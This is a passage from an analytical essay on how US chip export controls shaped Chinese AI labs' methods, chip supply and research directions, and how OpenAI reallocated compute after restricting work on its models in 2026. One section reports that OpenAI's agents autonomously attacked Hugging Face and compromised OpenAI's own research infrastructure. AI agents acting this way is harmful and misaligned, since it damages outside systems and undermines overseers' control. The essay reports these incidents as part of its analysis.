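In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a language model it trained on 2,048 H800 chips. The company's technical reports explain how it used these chips so efficiently.

DeepSeek first reduced the amount of computation needed for training. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took roughly 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would have needed about 18 times as many. This saving helps any developer that is short of chips, whatever type of chip it uses.

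A mixture of experts creates a new problem, however. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another, and slow communication was the H800's main weakness. DeepSeek dealt with it in several ways:

- Engineers often split a single calculation across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results at every layer of the network. DeepSeek avoided this technique in training because it depends heavily on the links that Nvidia had slowed down.
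- V3 could send each token to experts on no more than four servers. A token crossed the network to a server once and then travelled over the faster links inside it, which kept traffic between servers low.
- Even so, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that fed batches of data through the model from both ends, so that a chip could calculate for one batch while it exchanged data for another. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication.

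DeepSeek also stored many of the numbers used in training in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. This halves the memory they take up and can double the speed of calculation, but rounding errors can ruin a training run. To limit them, the engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale and added up results at higher precision. Another change, multi-head latent attention, compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens when it generates text. In V2, the previous model, it helped cut this storage by 93% compared with an older DeepSeek model. Nvidia had not reduced the H800's memory, so this change addressed the general cost of running models rather than a limit set by the controls.

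DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning without the second network that developers commonly train to judge how well an attempt is going. Instead, R1 made several attempts at each problem, and the software rewarded those that scored above their average. This saved memory and computation.

The final training run for DeepSeek's V3 took a little under two months and used 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that cost about $5.6 million. The widely repeated claim that DeepSeek had matched American models for $6 million comes from this figure, which leaves out earlier experiments. Such experiments may account for most of a lab's research compute.

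DeepSeek's changes to communication between chips are the clearest sign that the controls influenced its methods, because they work around a limit that Nvidia introduced to comply with the 2022 rules. Its other changes would have appealed to any company with a large computing bill. There is also some evidence of a wider shift. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China's relative research emphasis on compression, cheaper inference and similar topics grew after the 2022 controls. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese companies focus on efficiency partly because they have limited access to compute and capital, and partly because of the government's priorities.

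### Huawei and other domestic chips

Huawei, the telecommunications company that makes China's most powerful AI chips, supplied a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its 2023 share. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Mint. At first, Chinese labs mainly used domestic chips to run finished models and kept Nvidia's for training, but this is changing. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips it designed, according to *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* in The Straits Times. Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the work, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips.

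China still does not have enough chips, despite Chinese suppliers' larger share of its market. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's output that year would provide less than 4% of the computing power of the accelerators that Nvidia supplied worldwide, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Writing for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites a lower estimate, 1–2% of American production, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls. Huawei has gathered many of its chips in a huge data centre in Inner Mongolia, but it has only about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one.

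The equipment controls help explain the shortage. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, has trouble obtaining high-end tools and cannot produce the most advanced chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun making a type of HBM that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Some of the growth in "domestic" chips also came from a foreign factory. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to deceive Taiwan's TSMC into making about two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon from which Huawei assembles its processors.

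V5 will be a much better test of Huawei's chips than sales figures. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and frequent faults can waste much of that time. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who calls 2027 critical for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain such runs at close to Western performance.

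### Rented and smuggled chips

For the most demanding work, many Chinese companies found ways to keep using Nvidia's chips. After the 2023 rules stopped them from ordering through foreign affiliates, they turned to renting them. Mint reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) similarly puts their combined share at almost half.

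Smuggling cannot be measured directly, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first added up the chip exports alleged in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of resellers in China by their likely sales. The middle estimates were equivalent to about 530,000 and 700,000 H100s. The combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's compute at the time. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected.

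Trade records offer a partial check on the scale of chip smuggling to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Rented chips seem to matter more for frontier models than their share of China's total compute suggests. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than domestic chips. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The United States has never allowed sales of Blackwell chips to China, so those labs must have rented or smuggled them.

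The November 2026 rule threatens China's future supply of compute even more than its present one. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. Rented compute would have provided more than two fifths of that growth, rising from 1 million to 2.8 million. Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in America and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China, but industry insiders expect large enough clusters to be hard to find, according to Hindustan Times. Enforcement is also uncertain. Soon after the rule appeared, Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of sales to China, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will apply the rule firmly.

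### Distillation and open models

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had detected and disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has attributed the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to architectural changes and denied that they came from distillation.

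In a written response quoted by Lin, Chan expected blocks on distillation to hurt some labs sooner than limits on renting chips. Developers use distillation, which means training on other models' outputs, mainly after pretraining, to improve a model between major releases. They need rented chips most for the large pretraining runs that produce their next flagship model. A lab that lost access to both would have trouble improving its current model and replacing it.

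Chinese companies also release many of their best models openly, so anyone can download and adapt them. This can save compute as well as attract users, because outsiders run the models on their own chips and share improvements. Jin and colleagues tested whether American policy encouraged the trend by counting how often developers copied, or "forked", repositories of language-model code in the weeks around major US measures. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository associated with China and by 0.012 per repository associated with the United States. The general popularity of language models cannot easily explain the difference of 0.131.

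The difference was largest around chip controls, which is consistent with Chinese developers wanting models they could run themselves. However, forks only record what developers copied, so they can't explain why companies released their models. Both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls, and a little-known company has commercial reasons to give its model away. The controls probably strengthened a policy of open release that some Chinese companies would have followed anyway.

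### The gap with American models

Before autumn 2026, China's best models scored about as well as American models had six and a half months earlier, even though the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI compute (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress calculated that a compute advantage of this size should produce a lead of about 13 months, and attributed the smaller actual lead to distillation.

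The 13-month figure looks reasonable if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the previous section's example. A developer with equally good methods and a sixteenth of the compute would then be about 12 months behind. With 50-fold growth, it would be only eight and a half months behind, leaving just two months to attribute to distillation. The effect of distillation is therefore much less certain than the size of the gap. Some of the difference attributed to distillation could also come from published methods that Chinese labs copied and from their own good engineering.

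It is too early to measure the gap under the new rule, but several companies expect delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released major models about six months apart, and a person familiar with its operations said the interval could grow to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas compute. The president of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has admitted that training of its Hunyuan models will slow.

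ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could add six months to the American lead, nearly doubling it, if the government enforces the rule. The effect would vary considerably between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips and earn money from other businesses. Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors. According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba also depend more heavily on foreign data centres than other developers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips.

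### Did the controls backfire?

Some critics of the controls argue that scarcity made Chinese labs more inventive and helped them catch up. DeepSeek is the usual example, but it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to be legal under the first controls. These chips calculated as fast as H100s but had slower connections between them. DeepSeek's success therefore shows that good engineers could overcome a partial restriction, but it gives little indication of what they would have achieved without one. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency cannot replace raw compute at the frontier and that a developer needs both.

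The labs' own experience also suggests that scarce compute was a burden. Hindustan Times reported that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. In November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read so it could use more chips for training. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3, when customers were most eager to pay for it.

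80,000 Hours argues that Chinese labs, though inventive, could not have kept up without American help. If smuggled and rented chips make up more than two fifths of China's compute, they explain the small gap between Chinese and American labs better than any benefit from scarcity does. Scarcity may still have led DeepSeek to make improvements it would otherwise have postponed, even if it slowed the lab's progress overall.

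There is better evidence for another version of the argument, that the controls sped up the development of China's chip industry and that this will eventually free the country from American suppliers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers have turned increasingly to domestic suppliers since 2022, although the shift is clearest in older kinds of chips. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites studies finding that earlier American controls increased innovation and self-reliance in China.

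Economists disagree about whether US restrictions led Chinese firms to innovate more. Some have found that restricted firms applied for more patents, while others have found fewer and lower-quality patents. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* cites a study that found recent controls had no effect on innovation, but that debate is largely about whether the controls damage the American chip industry. None of this work measures whether Chinese AI labs found better methods than they would have with more chips.

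China was also pursuing self-sufficiency long before 2022, with well over $150 billion of state money for semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. Beijing itself pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei when it turned away H20s and H200s that Washington was willing to sell. The American controls may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on foreign chips, and they removed much of Huawei's competition. But they also denied Huawei's suppliers the tools and memory needed to produce more chips. Most likely, the controls made Chinese companies want domestic chips sooner and slowed the growth in their supply.

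### Other chips, but still language models

The move to domestic suppliers is the strongest evidence of redirection, even though Beijing shares responsibility for it. Chinese labs are adopting chips that are slower and harder to obtain than their previous ones, which they would have little reason to do without pressure from Washington or Beijing. American companies also use alternatives to Nvidia, but Anthropic, which trains models on Google and Amazon chips, can choose them for price or availability. The Chinese labs' switch is a grade two change. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips is a grade one change because it made language models cheaper to train.

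None of the leading companies has gone as far as grade three. DeepSeek's V5, Zhipu's GLM-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan are all language models. When these companies ran short of Nvidia chips, they looked for other chips to train language models on, although Barath Harithas of CSIS had predicted that China would try less conventional ways around the controls, such as hardware modelled on the brain. The Chinese state does support brain-inspired and embodied AI.

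## Did the controls turn China towards other routes to general AI?

China's leading AI companies stayed with language models under the controls, but several state institutes were working on other routes to general AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have described this work in studies since 2020, and think it could give China an advantage if language models fall short of general AI. If the chip controls prompted this work, the United States may have pushed a rival towards a better path, but the controls had little to do with it if Chinese scientists began it earlier and for their own reasons.

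### Chinese critics of language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects public statements by senior scientists who doubt that language models can reach general AI by themselves. Zhu Songchun, director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and the most critical of them, compares China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. He believes that larger models will still lack causal reasoning. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, thinks AI must imitate the brain's structure and the way it evolved. His team builds spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as real neurons do, and the timing of the pulses carries information.

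Other critics would keep language models and add to them. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, expects scaling to keep working but thinks general AI will also need embodiment and ideas from the brain. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, complains that language models waste compute and do not understand the physical world. He would combine them with explicit models of that world. The neuroscientist Pu Muming and the AI researcher Xu Bo suggest that learning rules found in the brain could replace backpropagation, the compute-intensive calculation of how to adjust each parameter during training.

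Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues that human-level AI has to be "embodied in the world". He also founded Zhipu, one of China's leading developers of language models. In January 2026 he told a conference in Beijing that his laboratory had been doing well in 2019 with knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked concepts, and with neural networks built for such data. The laboratory paused both lines of work and moved everyone to large models, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Tang's criticism of language models evidently hasn't stopped him from putting most of his effort into them.

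Hannas and colleagues also looked for these doubts in published research. They searched for papers since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that dealt with both general AI and language models. They found 35 in a CSET database and another 43 through a web search. They discarded 15 of the 78 as off topic, and a specialist picked 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of research on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

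This method can show that such research exists, but not how common it is. The specialist selected papers because they fitted the description, and nobody made a similar selection from American research for comparison. Many of the 24 papers also try to improve language models. Only three have "brain-inspired" in their titles, while others cover more efficient fine-tuning, better prompts or ways to adapt a model to a specialist field. Yang Zhilin, one of the authors, now runs Moonshot, another leading developer of language models.

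Official plans are better evidence that China wants to keep several routes open. In May 2023 Beijing's city government published a programme for general AI. One section had four items on language models (algorithms, data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware) and a fifth on "new paths" such as embodied and brain-inspired AI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China should pursue general AI in multiple ways. A month later Haidian, the Beijing district where more than 90 companies were developing large models, issued a three-year plan for embodied AI and humanoid robots. In the Beijing programme, at least, the alternatives look like a backup to a much larger commitment to language models.

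Hannas and colleagues contrast this with a Western "monoculture", warning that American and European companies have invested so heavily in language models that they could not quickly change course if the approach failed. The warning has held up poorly, because by 2026 Western investors had put about a billion dollars or more into each of several start-ups pursuing alternatives. Some Chinese researchers see the contrast the other way round. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the Beijing conference that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. He named OpenAI as the company most likely to produce the next paradigm.

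### Zhu Songchun's "small data, big tasks"

Zhu spent much of his career at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in 2020. Tensions between the United States and China had made it harder for him to collaborate and raise money in the United States, while China offered generous funding, according to NDTV's *Leading AI Expert Song-Chun Zhu Relocates To China Amid US-China Tech Rivalry*. BIGAI opened the same year with state support. CSET reports that BIGAI chose not to build very large language models and recruited about 30 top scientists who had studied at leading American and British universities. Zhu told senior officials that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons and reach space.

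In Zhu's terms, a language model is a case of "big data, small task". It learns from trillions of words, but the task it learns is only to predict the next token. BIGAI wants an agent that learns from little data and can then take on an unlimited range of tasks. Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, reports three requirements that Zhu sets for such an agent:

- It must be able to do tasks that its designers did not list in advance.
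- It must notice for itself what needs doing.
- It must act on values of its own rather than follow patterns in data.

A household robot that met these requirements might see a spilled drink, infer that somebody could slip, and wipe the floor without being told to. It would need some understanding of physical causes and people's intentions, and a reason to care about the result. Zhu thinks designers should build in the values that supply this reason, because they also direct what the agent explores and learns. He has proposed a "Tong Test", modelled on tests of infant development, that scores an agent on both abilities and values.

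BIGAI's results in 2025 and 2026 are modest compared with these ambitions. It has proposed an architecture called CUV, for cognition, utility and value, and in August 2025 it helped launch a business incubator in Shanghai. The incubator's start-ups work on problems such as analysing proteins and inspecting railways, according to Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026). Their products may be useful, but each does a specialised job, so they provide little evidence about whether Zhu's approach can produce general AI. BIGAI also does conventional work. Its recent papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, include methods for improving small language models and for training agents to operate computer interfaces.

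### The social simulator in Wuhan

The largest practical trial of these ideas is in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two projects there. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform that would spread AI through the city's industry and learn from its use. The platform's main model, Zidong Taichu, handles text, images and other kinds of data and reportedly has 100 billion parameters. It is a large generative model, although its developers want it to keep evolving through contact with real environments.

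The other project is closer to an alternative route. In November 2022 Peking University opened an institute in Wuhan with Zhu as chief scientist and began to develop a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator combines data about individuals, groups and public services to create a virtual society in a 3D environment. Each simulated person has needs and motives and interacts with the others. Officials can change a policy in the simulation and see how the population responds, or receive an early warning of trouble. Chen Shuo, who heads a BIGAI laboratory, said in March 2025 that the virtual society contained millions of people.

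The simulator is relevant to general AI because an agent in it can act, see the consequences and learn from them, which a model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot do. Hannas, Chang and Chou expect China to extend the system to other cities if it works. However, city officials could find the simulator useful for monitoring crowds or predicting how opinions spread even if it never led to general AI, so its survival would be weak evidence that the research route was succeeding.

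The AI computing centre in Wuhan that runs Zidong Taichu had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). An H100 can perform about one petaflop at the precision developers commonly use for training, so the centre probably had the computing power of around 400 H100s. Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026, which would give each company 25 times as much. The whole city expected to have 30,000 petaflops in 2025, but its computing centres also serve genetics, aerospace, defence and ordinary businesses.

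"Small data" approaches can still require a lot of compute. A 3D simulation of millions of people needs a great deal of processing, and the Wuhan developers spread the work over many machines. Spiking networks might eventually run on much less power than language models, but switching to simulated worlds would not by itself solve a country's chip shortage.

### Most of the programmes came before the controls

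China's interest in the brain as a model for AI is much older than the chip controls. Hannas and Chang, in the defence journal *PRISM*, trace Chinese work that combines neuroscience and AI back to at least 1999. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists ten major institutes for brain-inspired AI, of which three date from between 2002 and 2005 and seven from between 2014 and 2018.

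| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2006 | A national science plan makes brain science and cognition a top priority |
| 2014–2018 | Seven of the ten brain-inspired AI institutes open |
| 2016 | China makes brain-inspired research a major national project |
| 2020 | BIGAI opens |
| May 2021 | Wuhan announces its general AI platform |
| **October 2022** | **The United States introduces its chip controls** |
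| November 2022 | Peking University opens its institute in Wuhan |
| May 2023 | Beijing calls for "new paths" to general AI |
| April 2024 | Haidian publishes its embodied AI plan |
| January 2025 | The national science foundation invites research on several routes to general AI |
| August 2025 | BIGAI helps to launch the Shanghai incubator |

The controls cannot have caused anything in the upper half of the table. They are also unlikely to have led to the Wuhan institute, which opened only a month after they were imposed and almost certainly took longer than that to plan. Their influence on the later steps is harder to rule out, but ChatGPT may also have influenced those steps. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, and governments around the world began to pay more attention to general AI. The Beijing programme of May 2023, with its four items on language models, looks at least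 as much like a response to ChatGPT as to the chip shortage.

There are some signs that work on other routes grew after 2022. Qiyuan Lab, a Beijing laboratory led by a major general, has hired more people since 2023 to work on brain-computer interfaces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*. These interfaces connect the nervous system to a computer, so they may be more useful for medicine or the military than for general AI. In June 2026, the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence focused mainly on world models and AI agents, and held its first full-day forum on AI and neuroscience. More than 15 heads of embodied-AI companies worth about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) each attended, according to Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026).

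Those valuations are the best evidence that Chinese investors have moved towards an alternative route. But a robotics company may still depend on language models. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January conference that models for controlling robots essentially turn language into action. The timing also does not show that the controls caused this investment, because world models and robots attracted large investments in the West over the same period.

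Chinese scientists and officials had other reasons to diversify. The critics' scientific doubts resemble those of many Western researchers who have all the chips they need. China's manufacturing industry gives it an advantage in robotics, and Zhu says that its large population and wide range of industries provide many places to try out AI. Hannas and colleagues add that the Communist Party has a political motive, since it finds language models hard to censor because nobody fully understands how they produce their answers. An agent with values built in from the start may be easier to control, although Zhu has not yet shown that a general system would keep to those values.

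The desire for self-reliance is the motive most closely related to the chip controls. In the interview that Yuan reports, Zhu complained that an American "narrative" presents data, compute and chips as barriers that other countries cannot overcome, and that this destroys their confidence. He wants China to choose its own direction instead of following foreign fashions. Caixin's commentary explicitly presents BIGAI's approach as a way forward for China under American chip restrictions. The controls may well have made Zhu's argument more persuasive to officials, but he had chosen his approach by 2020, two years before the controls began.

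### Scarcity and the search for alternatives

Moonshot and Zhipu are among the companies most vulnerable to a chip shortage, and both still build language models. If the shortage had driven the search for other routes, such companies should have moved furthest from language models. Most of the alternative work is in state institutes that do not need to train a frontier model or serve millions of customers. Researchers there seem to have been continuing their existing work rather than leaving language models because of the controls.

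The shortage of compute may even have held back China's search for other routes. Lin estimated that American companies had between 10 and 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and said the American companies used much of it for next-generation research. His own team spent most of its compute on meeting customers' needs. A company in that position will probably cut speculative projects such as world models first, because customers notice a slow chatbot immediately but may never notice that this research has stopped. Lin also saw a possible benefit in scarcity, because teams with few chips have to design their algorithms and computing systems together, and might one day design a model and its chip together. That could give China more efficient language models, but it would not necessarily lead Chinese companies to other approaches.

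Tang's account of Chinese universities, in ChinaTalk's transcript, supports the same conclusion. He told the January conference that a few years earlier, companies had ten thousand advanced chips for every one in a university, and professors could hardly work on large models. By early 2026, he said, many universities had their own chips, the gap had narrowed to perhaps tenfold, and more academics were studying new designs. On this account, greater access to compute made the academic search for new methods possible. Tang also thinks that innovation comes when people have invested heavily in a method and its returns begin to fall. But falling returns would encourage American companies to look for alternatives too, so they cannot explain a change specific to China.

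None of the CSET studies measures what share of Chinese research goes to alternative routes, before or after 2022. In 2022, Hannas and colleagues described compute-intensive AI as the main focus of resources in China, as it was elsewhere. The resources they report for other work are substantial but not enormous. A park for brain-inspired AI in Shanghai had a budget of $1.5 billion in 2018, and BIGAI planned to employ a thousand researchers. By early 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, and the park's entire budget would have bought only a small fraction of them.

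Jin and colleagues compared efficiency research before and after the controls. A similar count of papers, grants and job advertisements for embodied learning, world models and spiking networks would show whether Chinese research had shifted towards these fields more than research elsewhere. Without such a count, the most reasonable judgement is that the controls did not start China's diversification and probably added little to it, though they may have helped advocates of self-reliance win some of the later funding.

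### After the rule of November 2026

The tighter limits on rented chips might yet produce a larger change, but so far companies have responded in familiar ways. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Alibaba may build fewer data centres than planned and that Chinese companies are giving domestic chips greater priority. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance. Neither the companies nor their lenders have announced plans to move that money into brain-inspired AI or world models.

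A shortage of compute could also lead engineers who train large models to move to where they can get it. Some Chinese founders have been leaving for Singapore, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* attributes this mainly to the attraction of American capital. Other researchers are returning to China. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, from May 2026, cites Yao, who joined Tencent, and Wu Yonghui, who left Google to lead research at ByteDance's AI division. Both companies build language models and had less compute than the American companies these researchers left, so pay, seniority and politics can evidently outweigh access to chips.

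It is too soon to expect much else, because changing route takes years. Companies also had less reason to change under the earlier controls, because many restricted chips still reached China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that these included Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If officials enforce the new limits, Moonshot, which relies heavily on foreign data centres, will be affected sooner than DeepSeek, which has been adapting its models to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot then shifted away from language models more than DeepSeek or Western labs did, that would be the first good evidence that scarce compute can change a company's route.

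## Where do compute and researchers go when a leading lab sets limits?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its newest models and then published figures on how it reassigned the processors. These figures record the movement of compute directly, whereas outsiders can only infer what Chinese companies did with their chips under the American controls. Because OpenAI's restrictions were voluntary and short, the figures show a lab's first reaction rather than a change of strategy.

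### OpenAI's restrictions of July and August 2026

Two events led to the restrictions. First, OpenAI's AI agents launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to Fortune (2026). Second, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on July 20 it shut down the service that runs containers, the closed-off software environments used in training. It restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold in mid-August while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

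The second event concerned Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. On August 18 OpenAI still had many Astra workloads to move to more secure systems and was moving safety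 and alignment work first. It released the model on September 3.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after August 7, the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) assigned to Astra-class models fell by "a further 59.2 percent". The number assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra's share of the GPUs in the workloads that OpenAI analysed fell from about 25% to 11%, while the total number in use fell by only about 2%. If Astra had 100 GPUs before the restriction, it lost 59 and the other models gained 50, which is a 17.2% rise only if they already had about 290.

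OpenAI interprets this as substitution, and its staff also described finding other uses for compute that they could no longer use on Astra. That restriction applied to one model, so researchers still had plenty of others to work on. The July restrictions left them with fewer alternatives, because OpenAI shut down the container service that many training runs shared. Total RL compute fell sharply, as teams had to rebuild their workflows before they could resume.

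The August figures cover only RL workloads in a single week, so they cannot show whether the shift lasted or whether any chips went to world models or another alternative route. The other classes of model were presumably language models too. If so, the move does not reach even grade one, because researchers used the same kind of training on a different model. The starting point was also unusual because most of the GPUs running Astra between July 20 and August 6 were testing safety and security improvements. The restriction therefore moved chips away from a model on which researchers were already doing relatively little ordinary development.

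OpenAI introduced the August rule to keep a dangerous model in secure systems, and the rule could succeed at that even if every GPU stayed busy. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* said that compute "moved rather than stopped", and treated this as a sign of how little a safety restriction achieves. That test is too harsh for this rule, though it would be fair if the purpose had been to slow the company's research as a whole.

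### Why a limit on one quantity moves effort to another

When a rule limits one of the inputs that make a model capable, the developer can shift the freed compute to the others. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 70 points to a model's score and each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 30. A lab with 100 units of compute gets the best score by using 70 for pretraining and 30 for RL. If a rule then limits pretraining to 35 units, the lab loses 70 × log₁₀(70/35), or about 21 points. By moving the spare 35 units to RL, it gains back 30 × log₁₀(65/30), or about 10 points.

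The lab still uses all its compute, but it recovers only about half of the lost performance because the alternative use is less productive. For the same reason, OpenAI's other models may have gained much less from the extra GPUs than Astra lost. Reallocating compute weakens a limit, but cancels it only if the alternative use is nearly as productive as the original.

Laws that use training compute as a sign of capability have a related weakness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In January 2025, Caputo warned that governments were assuming more advanced AI would come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per question.

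A model with 200 billion parameters needs roughly 4 × 10^11 operations to generate one token. A direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, while an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The longer answer may be much better, but the extra operations do not count towards a training threshold, even if regulators count the reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason.

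Labs moved to reasoning because larger pretraining runs were bringing disappointing returns, not because of the thresholds. The thresholds mostly require paperwork, and OpenAI released o1 before either American state passed its law. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports that OpenAI used about ten times as much pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 as for its predecessor and then quietly retired the model, while RL on existing models produced the large improvements of o1 and o3. OpenAI's loss figures fit this explanation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, points out that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so almost all of the company's progress in those years came from later training stages and reasoning.

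Lawmakers could lower the threshold, and since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would cover more of Anthropic's own models, most of which needed fewer than 10^26 operations that year. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects algorithms to keep improving so quickly that a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Any fixed threshold would then cover less of the frontier each year.

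### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting a model's ability to predict text instead of the compute used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, made the case on November 22. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The measure they favour is perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. To calculate it, researchers give the model a text that it did not see in training and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

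loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss

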